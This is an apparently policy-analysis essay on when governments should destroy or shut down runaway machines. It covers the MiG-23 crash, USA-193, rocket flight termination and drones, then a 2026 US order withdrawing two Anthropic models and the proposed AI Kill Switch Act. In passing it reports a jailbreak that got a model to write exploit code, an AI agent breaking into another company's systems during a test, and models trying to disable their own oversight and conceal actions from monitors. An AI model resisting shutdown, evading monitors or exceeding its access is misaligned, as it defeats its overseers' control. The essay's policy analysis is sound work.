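The pilots of two American F-15s from a base in the Netherlands intercepted the MiG and reported that its cockpit was empty. They had permission to shoot it down, but waited because the plan was to do so over the North Sea. The MiG ran out of fuel before it got there, turned south and crashed into a house at Bellegem, near Kortrijk in Belgium, after flying about 900 kilometres. The crash killed Wim Delaere, who was eighteen.

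The formula gives little reason to think the F-15s should have fired earlier. The FAA's guidance gives smaller aircraft a casualty area of up to about 10,000 square feet (930 m²), and Belgium then had roughly 325 people per square kilometre. If the MiG resembled such an aircraft, a crash at a random spot in Belgium would have produced up to 0.3 expected casualties. Shooting it down over similar country would probably have been about as dangerous, and the missile would have added its own risk. Waiting gave the pilots some chance of bringing the MiG down over water, where it would probably have hurt nobody.

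Waiting would have been the wrong choice only if the MiG had earlier passed over much emptier ground, or if the pilots had good reason to think it could not reach the sea. Its range depended on how much fuel it had left, and the people who knew that were in the Soviet Union. A telephone call from them might have done more to protect the people of Bellegem than shooting the aircraft down. Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, complained that the Soviet authorities had given no prompt warning and had been slow to say whether the aircraft carried dangerous weapons.

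### The satellite USA-193

The American spy satellite USA-193 stopped responding soon after its launch in December 2006. By early 2008 it was about to fall out of orbit with roughly 450 kilograms of hydrazine, a toxic fuel, still in its tank. President George W. Bush decided to destroy it, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates gave the final order. On 20 February 2008, Washington time, the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired a modified missile-defence interceptor from the Pacific and hit the satellite at a height of about 250 kilometres. Nearly all the debris burned up within weeks.

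The officials who announced the plan conceded that the satellite was unlikely to fall on a populated area, but they worried that the tank might survive re-entry and leak. General James Cartwright, then the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the gas could cover an area of about two football fields. People there might need a doctor, and anyone who stayed close and breathed in a lot of it could die.

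They did not give a figure for expected casualties, but we can make a rough estimate. Two American football fields cover about 0.01 km². In 2008 the Earth had about 13 people per square kilometre, counting the oceans, so on average about 0.13 people would have been inside the cloud. Expected casualties would be much lower, since the tank might have broken up on the way down and most people would have walked away from the gas. Yet even a hundredth of 0.13 is more than ten times the 0.0001 expected casualties that American rules now allow for a commercial re-entry. On those assumptions, concern for the public was a sufficient reason to act.

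Russia's defence ministry suspected that the operation was a cover for testing an anti-satellite weapon. China had destroyed one of its own satellites a year earlier, and the United States had not shot one down since 1985. The US government denied that it was conducting a test, but some American physicists doubted that the tank would have reached the ground intact. The operation could have been both a safety measure and a test, because the interception would show that the weapon worked whatever the reason for firing it. The government could have made the suspicion much less plausible by publishing its estimate of the risk and its assumptions about the tank. Officials have a particular duty to publish such estimates when they could benefit in other ways from destroying a machine.

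### Autonomous flight termination

For decades, a safety officer on the ground tracked each rocket and could send a command to destroy it. *Operator in rocket blast hit self destruct when problem became clear* (Nicks, 2014) reports that an Antares rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station got into trouble seconds after lift-off, and an operator triggered its destruction.

On many newer rockets, a computer on board does this job, in four steps:

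1. Before launch, engineers simulate ways in which the rocket could fail and set the flight safety limits. To estimate conditional casualties, the FAA recommends at least 300 simulated failures of each type for each interval of the flight, normally one second.
2. They load the limits into the onboard computer.
3. During the flight, the computer uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to calculate where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment.
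4. If that point crosses a limit, or the rocket breaks another of the stored rules, the computer fires the charges or cuts the engines. Nobody on the ground gives an order.

Replacing safety officers with an automatic system removes little human discretion because, as Wilde points out, the officers also followed rules written before launch. The automatic system mainly saves the time an officer needs to see the problem and react, and it does not need a radio link.

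Automatic destruction seems to have protected people on the ground during a recent Japanese launch. According to Particle.news' *SpaceOne's Kairos 3 Ends Flight About One Minute After Launch*, SpaceOne's third Kairos rocket ended its own flight 68.8 seconds after lift-off, at a height of about 29 kilometres. The company thought the autonomous safety system had probably triggered this, but was still looking for the cause. The rocket and its five satellites were lost, seemingly falling into the Pacific about 150 kilometres to the south, and local authorities reported no damage on the ground.

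The best-known failure of an automatic destruct system occurred on the first test flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023. The rocket began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico, and the onboard system "automatically issued a destruct command", Aerospace America reports. The command was correct and timely, and the charges went off, but they were too weak to break up the rocket immediately. It stayed in one piece for about 40 more seconds. Wayne Monteith, a former head of commercial space transportation at the FAA, told the magazine that he could not think of a bigger issue for the company. The delay did no harm because the rocket was over water.

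### The case for and against deciding in advance

Engineers who write a destruction rule months before a launch can base it on thousands of simulations and have a regulator check it, which isn't possible for a decision made in ten seconds. The rule also applies equally to everyone under the flight path, and it applies whatever the payload is worth, whereas a person might hesitate to destroy an expensive one.

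Automatic systems also keep working when nobody on the ground can see what is happening, but even one that works as intended can drop wreckage near people. On 16 January 2025, the upper stage of a Starship caught fire on its way to space and stopped sending data. It broke up about three minutes later, and SpaceX later concluded that the onboard destruct system had triggered on its own. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands, where a car was reportedly damaged, and airliners had to wait or divert.

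The main objection to automatic destruction is that it depends on engineers' predictions of how the rocket will perform. SpaceOne's first Kairos rocket destroyed itself five seconds after lift-off in March 2024. The company found that the rocket had no fault. Its motor had produced slightly less thrust than the engineers predicted, so the rocket fell below the minimum speed they had set and the computer triggered its destruction. An experienced officer might have seen that the rocket was slow but working properly, but might also have hesitated to destroy one that really was failing so soon after lift-off.

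A fixed rule also cannot respond to facts that nobody included in it. A fishing boat may have strayed into the danger area, or a crowd may have gathered on a beach that the population map shows as empty. A person on the ground who learns this can act on it only if the system has a human override, and many autonomous systems are designed to work without human input. An override would help in those rare cases, but it would bring back the reliance on a radio link and the risk of human hesitation that the automatic system was meant to remove.

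For rockets, the case for deciding in advance is the stronger one, because failures happen too fast for much human judgement and most mistakes destroy only a rocket. Astrobotic's *Xodiac's 176th Flight Update* describes a small test rocket in the Mojave Desert that detected an anomaly while still inside its planned flight envelope. It ended its own flight and crashed onto its launch pad, injuring nobody because nobody was underneath.

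### Why a city is different

A launch company can close roads, warn ships and aircraft, and choose a path over the sea, so that destroying a vehicle on a false alarm hurts nobody. A drone over a city has no empty space beneath it. In the worked example, a shot over the town was more dangerous than doing nothing, so an automatic system that destroyed every drone outside its limits would often increase the danger. The American rule against aborts that increase risk would prohibit destroying many of those drones.

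The engineers also know far more about the rocket than police are likely to know about a stray drone. They know the rocket's mass, its fuel, how it is likely to break up and who lives under its path. Police may not know what the drone weighs, and people in a city move around from hour to hour.

Drones over cities need a far lower limit on expected casualties per flight than rockets do, because there could be far more flights. A limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch is strict when there are a few hundred launches a year. If a city had 10,000 drone flights a day and each carried that much risk, the drones would kill or seriously injure one person a day on average.

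These differences count against automatic destruction over a city, but not against deciding in advance how a malfunctioning drone should end its flight. The FAA's guidance treats a landing at an emergency site as a form of flight abort, and a flight termination system need not use explosives. A city could require heavy drones to carry a parachute and a stored map of rooftops, rivers and parks where they can come down. A drone that lost its link would automatically head for one of these sites. If it detected a fault that wasn't there, the result would usually be an unnecessary landing.

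An interceptor that fires automatically at other people's drones is much harder to accept than a rocket's termination system, which acts only on the rocket that carries it and with the owner's agreement. The interceptor would have to identify a drone, determine whether it was dangerous and estimate where the drone and the interceptor itself would fall, over people who had no warning. A person should still give the order to fire, using a map prepared in advance that shows where firing would do more harm than good.

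## Government power to shut down AI systems, and the harm a shutdown can do

Shutting down an AI model can harm the people who rely on it, wherever they are. This harm can be easy to overlook because a shutdown drops no wreckage. Many people may rely on a model, often through a hospital or bank that has built it into its own software. In June 2026 a US government order, issued under an export law, took two leading models out of use worldwide. A bill in Congress would create a power designed for shutting down AI models, but it has not passed.

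### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

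Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model in any country. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

Although the letter did not order a shutdown, Anthropic could obey it only by cutting off everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that both models would go offline for all customers, while its older models kept running. The order applied on paper only to foreigners, but it had a broader effect than an order to disable one dangerous capability would have had.

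The government was concerned about misuse rather than malfunction. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later replied that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

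On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's. Until then, the order had denied Anthropic's foreign employees access to a model whose safeguards the company was trying to improve. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had by then trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

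### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular export and takes effect without public consultation. In it, the department cited two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including Russia and China. Section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

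Neither power fits the order well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that section 744.22 concerns a defined set of countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. A more basic problem is that users never receive the model. They send a question and get an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

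Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export law. A bill to extend the law to remote access was pending in Congress when the letter arrived, which suggests legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

The government's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, giving access to the model begins to resemble transferring it. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reverse engineer ordinary software, yet the regulations do not treat handing over that software as a release merely because it can be reverse engineered. But a court might take distillation more seriously,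 because Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do it.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide the case.

### The case for the order, and the missing standard

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's position as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the order was based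 on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

If Sacks has the facts right, this is a reasonable argument. Attackers can use a jailbreak within hours, and Congress had given officials no better tool. A shutdown is also reversible, whereas damage from a serious cyberattack may not be.

But Anthropic disputes the facts, saying that officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A person close to the company, quoted in the Miami Herald, said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic is an interested party and ran the comparison with other models itself. If the comparison is sound, withdrawing Fable 5 achieved very little, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it elsewhere. The order would then be hard to justify even under the German test of suitability.

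Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government had a plausible legal argument. His main objection is that the letter was "standardless". No rule specified how dangerous a model had to be, how good the evidence had to be, or what a company had to do to get its model back. He wants Congress to set standards and a procedure.

Four House members, two from each party, raised the same concern in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and who would decide on restoring access. Kessler gave no standard in his evidence in July. He said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do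 review licence applications.

The lack of a standard is more serious here than it would be for a runaway drone. Several people can watch a drone approach a town and check one another's judgement, but outsiders usually cannot see the technical evidence needed to judge the danger of a jailbreak. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even if officials acted only out of concern about cyberattacks, they had no published test they could use to prove it.

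Both sides agree that such a power should exist. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

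Lieu's bill adds a commercial test to its $100 million threshold for computing power. To meet this test, the company that operates the system must offer it to others, for example as an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test could exclude the newest models. If "such technology" means the particular model, the bill would not cover any model in the calendar year of its release. Fable 5, for example, was three days old when the Commerce Department acted and had earned nothing in 2025. The test would not exclude new models in this way if the phrase means the company's AI systems in general. The Secretary of Homeland Security could clarify the meaning in the annual update to the definitions of covered companies and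 systems that the bill would require.

The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In an interview reported by his office in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu said that developers cannot really fix such models once people have copied and changed them. He is right, and a legal power would not change that. A government could still order hosting companies within its reach to stop running a dangerous open model, but it could not shut down every private copy.

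### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary of Homeland Security could give an order only after a "covered incident" outside structured testing. The incidents the bill lists are interference with a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, pursuit of an unintended goal (loss of control), and concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

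Read literally, "loss of control" could include a customer service agent that gives refunds against instructions because it has begun to put customer satisfaction above everything else. The list therefore covers a very wide range of small faults, but it omits a grave danger that has not yet led to an incident.

The sponsors claim more for the bill than its wording supports. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says the bill addresses the problems behind both the June order and the OpenAI breach, and covers deployed models with "insufficient guardrails". But weak safeguards are not a covered incident. A jailbroken model usually does what its user wants, and the Amazon researchers' demonstration killed nobody and destroyed nothing. The government might argue that a jailbreak alters the system's safety restrictions without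 permission, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control, but in that example the system itself makes the change.

The bill also fits the OpenAI breach poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines adversarial testing as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment stopped being controlled when the agent reached another company's servers. That is a good argument about testing, but OpenAI still was not offering the model to others.

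Congress could fix this with a phrase from elsewhere in the bill, where the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to act on "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Such evidence could also justify a government order, limited at first to a few days and to measures short of a full shutdown.

### What the Secretary could order

Companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a system from producing answers, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days. The Secretary would have 90 days to write the rules and would act through the director of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency.

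While writing them, the Secretary must consider requiring a graduated set of measures. A company might slow the system down or cut its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the system, shut it down, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. This last measure has no real counterpart for a runaway drone, because it addresses both the danger and the dependence on the system.

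In an emergency, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order, which must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, says a shutdown should be used "only when nothing less will do". The bill contains no such requirement, though a court might read one into the word "proportionate".

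That word is also limited in scope, because the bill applies it to the incident that prompted the order and does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm the order would cause. The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure is a factor for the Secretary to consider only when writing the general rules. Suppose a system that handles ambulance calls in twenty cities conceals an action from its monitor. A Secretary who shut it down overnight could argue that the concealment was serious and immediate, and that the bill requires nothing more. Under the proportionality tests in German law, the Secretary would also have to weigh the harm to callers. Moving the infrastructure factor into the clause on emergency orders would remove most of this problem.

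A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA must then verify that it has. Since the weights survive, the order shuts the system down without destroying it. The company can restore the system if the order was a mistake, and investigators can look for the fault. But the dangerous model still exists, so somebody has to protect the stored copy from theft.

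### Petition, court review and fines

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours after the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the system would stay off in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, if it filed within 60 days.

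A petition does not suspend the order, which makes sense because otherwise any company could keep a dangerous system running by filing one. But if the government may enforce an order before defending it, the order should expire unless the government renews it with reasons. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no test for lifting one, so it leaves open one of the main questions that the four House members, including Lieu, put to Lutnick.

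The bill gives only the company a right to petition. A hospital that lost its software would have no formal way to say so, even though its interests may differ from the company's. In June, Anthropic negotiated with the government while Anthropic's customer Legion went to court.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $500 million a year from a system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would be ruinous. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more than $20 million a day. For the largest companies, the more effective threat is probably a court order, which the Attorney General could seek.

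### Progress in Congress and California

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Cruz said the bill concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, a narrower scope than Lieu's list of incidents. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the Hugging Face breach for a planned investigation.

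California adopted outside checks on AI companies but did not require a kill switch. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which provides for a register of AI auditors. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability.

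If a state ordered a shutdown, the company would face a version of the problem Anthropic had in June, because it would have to separate that state's users from everyone else or stop service for all of them. Location is easier to check than nationality, but a company in another state may be using the model to serve customers in the state that ordered the shutdown. This is a good reason for the power to order shutdowns to be federal, whatever Congress decides about state rules on testing and reporting.

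### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill brings large data centres under the rules for essential services. It also lets a minister give directions to regulated companies when national security requires it and the direction is proportionate. A proposed amendment would add an emergency power over AI. If ministers used such a power against a data centre instead of a developer, they would not need the developer's cooperation, but they could do more damage, because one building may run a dangerous model alongside a hospital's records system and a bank's payments, and cutting off its electricity would stop all of them.

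The EU's AI Act is law, although some of its duties apply later than others. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. For general-purpose models such as Fable 5, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing.

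These are product safety powers whose procedures may take days or weeks, so they suit a system that is slowly doing harm better than one that is currently attacking a power grid. But the phrase "safe state" addresses a problem that the American bill largely leaves to later rules.

### When a stopped machine is still dangerous

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind. Cars stopped at junctions and blocked the road while the city was trying to keep streets clear for emergency crews. Waymo suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over and park so that it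 could return them to its depots in groups.

Each car stopped as a precaution, which is usually right for a single car, but harm resulted because many cars stopped in the same places at the same time. A government that cut off the software controlling a whole fleet could expect the same result on a larger scale, with passengers inside some of the cars. It should instead order the company to accept no new trips, finish or shorten the current ones, and park the cars. That takes perhaps half an hour longer, which is acceptable unless the cars are hitting people.

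Financial regulators have defined "stop" more precisely than most other regulators. EU rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the exchanges they use. The firm's computers keep running, and its staff can still see what has happened. This "kill function" does not undo completed trades, so someone still has to deal with whatever the faulty program has bought.

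Knight Capital, an American brokerage, showed in 2012 why a firm should build and test such a function in advance. On 1 August a faulty installation left old code active on one of its eight servers, and the firm sent millions of unintended orders into the market. Staff trying to stop the losses removed the new code from the other seven servers, where it had been working properly. This made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

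A shutdown order may also arrive when an AI agent is halfway through a task, such as moving patients' records from one database to another. A sudden stop could leave some records in neither. Companies should therefore have to identify the tasks that an agent must finish or reverse before it stops, and prove in drills that it can. But an agent that is itself the danger should be stopped immediately, since it might use the extra minutes to do more harm.

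### People who depend on the system

The June order showed, on a small scale, how shutting down an AI system can disrupt the work of those who depend on it. Legion said that losing Fable 5 had significantly affected its business. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the order interrupted some of the work being done to prevent cyberattacks, which was also the order's purpose. Neither account shows that anyone was hurt. But the two models were only three days old, and Anthropic's older models were still available. The effects would probably be far worse if the government shut down a model that hospitals and emergency services had used for two years.

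Whether to stop such a system at once depends on how well people can manage without it. Consider a hypothetical AI system that checks prescriptions in several hundred hospitals and has a fault that lets 20 serious errors through each day. If the hospitals lose the system without warning, 50 errors get through on the first day, 30 on the second, and 15 on the third, when they have called in more pharmacists. With two days' notice, they could have those pharmacists ready before the system stops.

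| Choice | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Stop it at once | 50 | 30 | 15 | 95 |
| Prepare for two days, then stop it | 20 | 20 | 15 | 55 |

A prepared shutdown is the best of the three options, and an immediate one is the worst over these three days. If the fault let 60 errors through each day, an immediate shutdown would be better than a prepared one, because it would still lead to 95 errors while the prepared one would lead to 135. Officials therefore need to know the error rate both with and without the system. The developer is unlikely to know the rate without it, but the hospitals might, which is another reason to give them a say in the procedure.

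The patients are bystanders, like people under a drone's flight path, but it is less clear whether an official who shuts the system down kills them or lets them die. Jeff McMahan argued in 1993 that the answer depends largely on who was providing the help. Someone who withdraws his own ongoing help usually lets the other person die, whereas someone who removes help that another person is providing may be killing. On that view, a company that turns off its own system is in a different moral position from a government that forces it to. If the stricter duty not to kill applies to the government, officials need strong evidence before they shut down a system that keeps identifiable people alive, and should normally have a replacement ready.

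An older version of the same model is often the quickest backup. It will not help if it has the same fault, and a hospital's software may not work properly with it unless someone has tested the two together. It may also be overloaded if millions of users switch to it within an hour. The law should require companies that sell AI for critical uses to test their backups regularly and to tell customers how much of the normal load those backups can handle.

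In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interviewee says that businesses need their own way to stop an outside supplier's AI when it misbehaves in their systems. Such a switch is less disruptive than a national shutdown. A hospital that notices wrong doses, for example, can disconnect its own copy of the service without affecting other customers. But local switches are too slow to stop a fault that spreads between customers or that each customer sees only a small part of.

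Under a June 2026 presidential memorandum quoted by Just Security, companies must not be able to disable an AI system that national security staff rely on unless the government knows and approves. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The two rules could conflict for a model that soldiers and the public both use, unless the soldiers have a separate copy with its own controls.

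### A switch that attackers could use

A mechanism that can stop a system for everyone is an obvious target. An enemy who gained control of it could turn off hospitals' and companies' AI all at once without breaking into any of them, and a criminal could threaten to do so for money. Researchers who discussed remote controls on AI chips in 2024 gave a similar warning, according to Slashdot. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), goes further, arguing that a compulsory switch would itself cause disaster.

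The objection is weaker for models that run on a company's own servers. The company can already turn those models off, as Anthropic did within hours, so an attacker who takes over its controls can already turn them off too. A law adds danger if it leads companies to build a new remote channel, particularly one that a government office can operate directly. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require such a channel. The Secretary would send an order to the company, whose staff would carry it out.

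Someone who convincingly impersonated a CISA official might use a forged order to get a company to shut down a healthy system, and the threat of a $20 million daily fine would discourage staff from taking time to check. The bill does not require a procedure for confirming that an order is genuine. Two officials could confirm it through separate channels agreed in advance, which would take a few minutes. Requiring two company employees to carry out the shutdown together would also prevent a single angry or bribed employee from doing it alone.

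The controls must also be out of reach of the model they are meant to stop. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers should not have permission to change their shutdown controls. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supports the bill and says that advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests. The bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident, but the standards the Secretary is to publish on how to carry out a shutdown are only voluntary. Those standards are due 180 days after enactment, while the compulsory rules are due after 90, so companies might have to build the ability to shut systems down before they see the government's advice.

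### Who decides, what stops, and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) say that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would activate the switches, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. The proposals' sponsors had given partial answers before the article appeared in October.

The proposal would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, with advice from two other senior officials and a report to Congress after each order. The Next Web points out that this would give the power to an administration that had blacklisted one of the main AI companies. Courts have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was lawful. Lieu belongs to the opposing party but still wants the government to have the power, presumably because he expects the power to outlast this administration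 and thinks improvising, as the government does now, is worse. He argues that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure". That is a persuasive reason to have a procedure, but the consultation gives little protection because all three officials serve the same president. A technical panel whose members serve fixed terms could review each order within a few days without delaying the first response.

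The sponsors point to the graduated measures as a way to limit what an order stops. An order could suspend one account or one pattern of use, which would have suited the jailbreak in June far better than cutting off users by nationality. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, and other companies build their own products on such models, so an order against "the system" might stop one product or hundreds. The Secretary should have to name the products, functions and users that an order covers, and the company should have to say beforehand which services depend on each model.

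The sponsors use a list of covered incidents to define when a shutdown is allowed, but the list includes minor faults and omits serious dangers that have not yet caused harm. Lieu told CNBC that his bill does not slow down model development and only requires that someone can shut a model down if a flaw appears afterwards. He compares the switch to a product recall. Regulators can recall a car for a potentially fatal defect without waiting for ten deaths, and they normally tell the manufacturer what it must repair before it can sell the car again. His bill should likewise allow a shutdown before harm occurs and require the government to tell the developer what it must fix before the system can return to use.

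## Systems abroad, at sea and in international airspace

A government can order a company within its borders to shut down an AI model, but it has no such authority over a data centre in another country, or over a foreign ship or aircraft on or above the high seas. If it acts without permission, it may violate the other state's rights as well as the owner's. The leading precedent involves an oil tanker, which was not an autonomous system but, like a faulty drone, endangered a country even though no one was attacking that country.

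### The Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying 121,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran aground on a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Cornwall. The ship flew the Liberian flag and belonged to an American subsidiary of the Union Oil Company of California, according to *Torrey Canyon* by Cedre, a French research centre on water pollution. The reef lay outside British territorial waters, so Britain had no ordinary authority over the ship.

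The British tried milder measures for ten days. Navy ships carrying detergent set off within four hours, according to NOAA's record of the spill, *Torrey Canyon; Lands End, England*. Crews sprayed about 10,000 tonnes of dispersant, some of it more toxic than the oil. Salvors tried to pull the ship off the reef but failed. Harold Wilson's government then decided to bomb the ship. On 28 March naval aircraft dropped 41 bombs of 1,000 pounds each, and 23 hit, according to a *Guardian* retrospective that GeoGarage (2017) reposted. Other aircraft dropped napalm to burn off the oil.

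Britain never offered a legal justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said that it had bombed the ship only after everything else had failed. No state protested, according to a legal commentary published by the United Nations. The lack of protest is weak evidence that the bombing was lawful, because the ship was a wreck with nobody aboard and Liberia had little left to defend. If Britain had bombed a tanker that tugs could still have saved, Liberia or the owner would probably have objected.

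### The 1969 Intervention Convention

Two years later, governments meeting in Brussels adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), in force since 1975. Article I lets a coastal state take measures on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" to its coastline or related interests, such as fishing, tourism and public health. The danger must come from oil pollution after a collision, a stranding or a similar incident, and the state must have reason to expect major harm.

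Before acting, the state must consult the other states affected, particularly the flag state, where the ship is registered. It must also notify people whose interests the measures may affect, such as the owners of the ship and cargo, and take their views into account. In cases of extreme urgency it may act without doing either. Britain could not have used that exception for the bombing, because it had ten days, which was enough time to consult Liberia. A state could use it if an uncrewed tanker with failed steering were an hour from its coast. Even then, the state would have to do its best to avoid risk to human life and report its actions afterwards.

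Under Article V, measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage and must stop once they have achieved their aim. In judging proportionality, the state must consider three factors:

1. how much damage is likely if it does nothing, and how probable that damage is;
2. how likely the measures are to work;
3. how much damage the measures themselves may cause.

This is close to a comparison of expected harm. It sets a higher standard of effectiveness than the German suitability test, which a measure passes if it might help in some cases. On these factors, the bombing of the Torrey Canyon was easy to defend. Oil was already coming ashore, and the bombs could do little further damage to a wreck. The chance of success was the weakest part of the case, since nobody had much experience of burning a tanker's cargo at sea and nearly half the bombs missed.

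Article VI requires a state that breaches the Convention to pay for damage caused by measures beyond what was reasonably necessary. If the measures stay within that limit, the shipowner gets no compensation under the article, even if the ship is lost. Officials therefore have reason to record what they knew and which alternatives they tried, because an arbitrator may later have to decide whether they went further than necessary.

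The Convention does not apply to warships or to government ships on non-commercial service. A 1973 protocol, in force since 1983, extends it to other dangerous substances. If a substance is not on the protocol's list, the intervening state has to prove that the substance poses a comparable danger. No similar treaty covers aircraft or software.

### The plea of necessity

Where no treaty gives permission, a state may be able to plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the main conditions, which the Commission had already drafted, reflect customary law. In that case, the court rejected Hungary's plea that danger to the environment justified stopping work on a system of dams on the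 Danube that it had promised Czechoslovakia it would build.

A state that relies on Article 25 must meet all of these conditions:

1. It must be protecting an essential interest. States have invoked the safety of their population, their finances and the natural environment.
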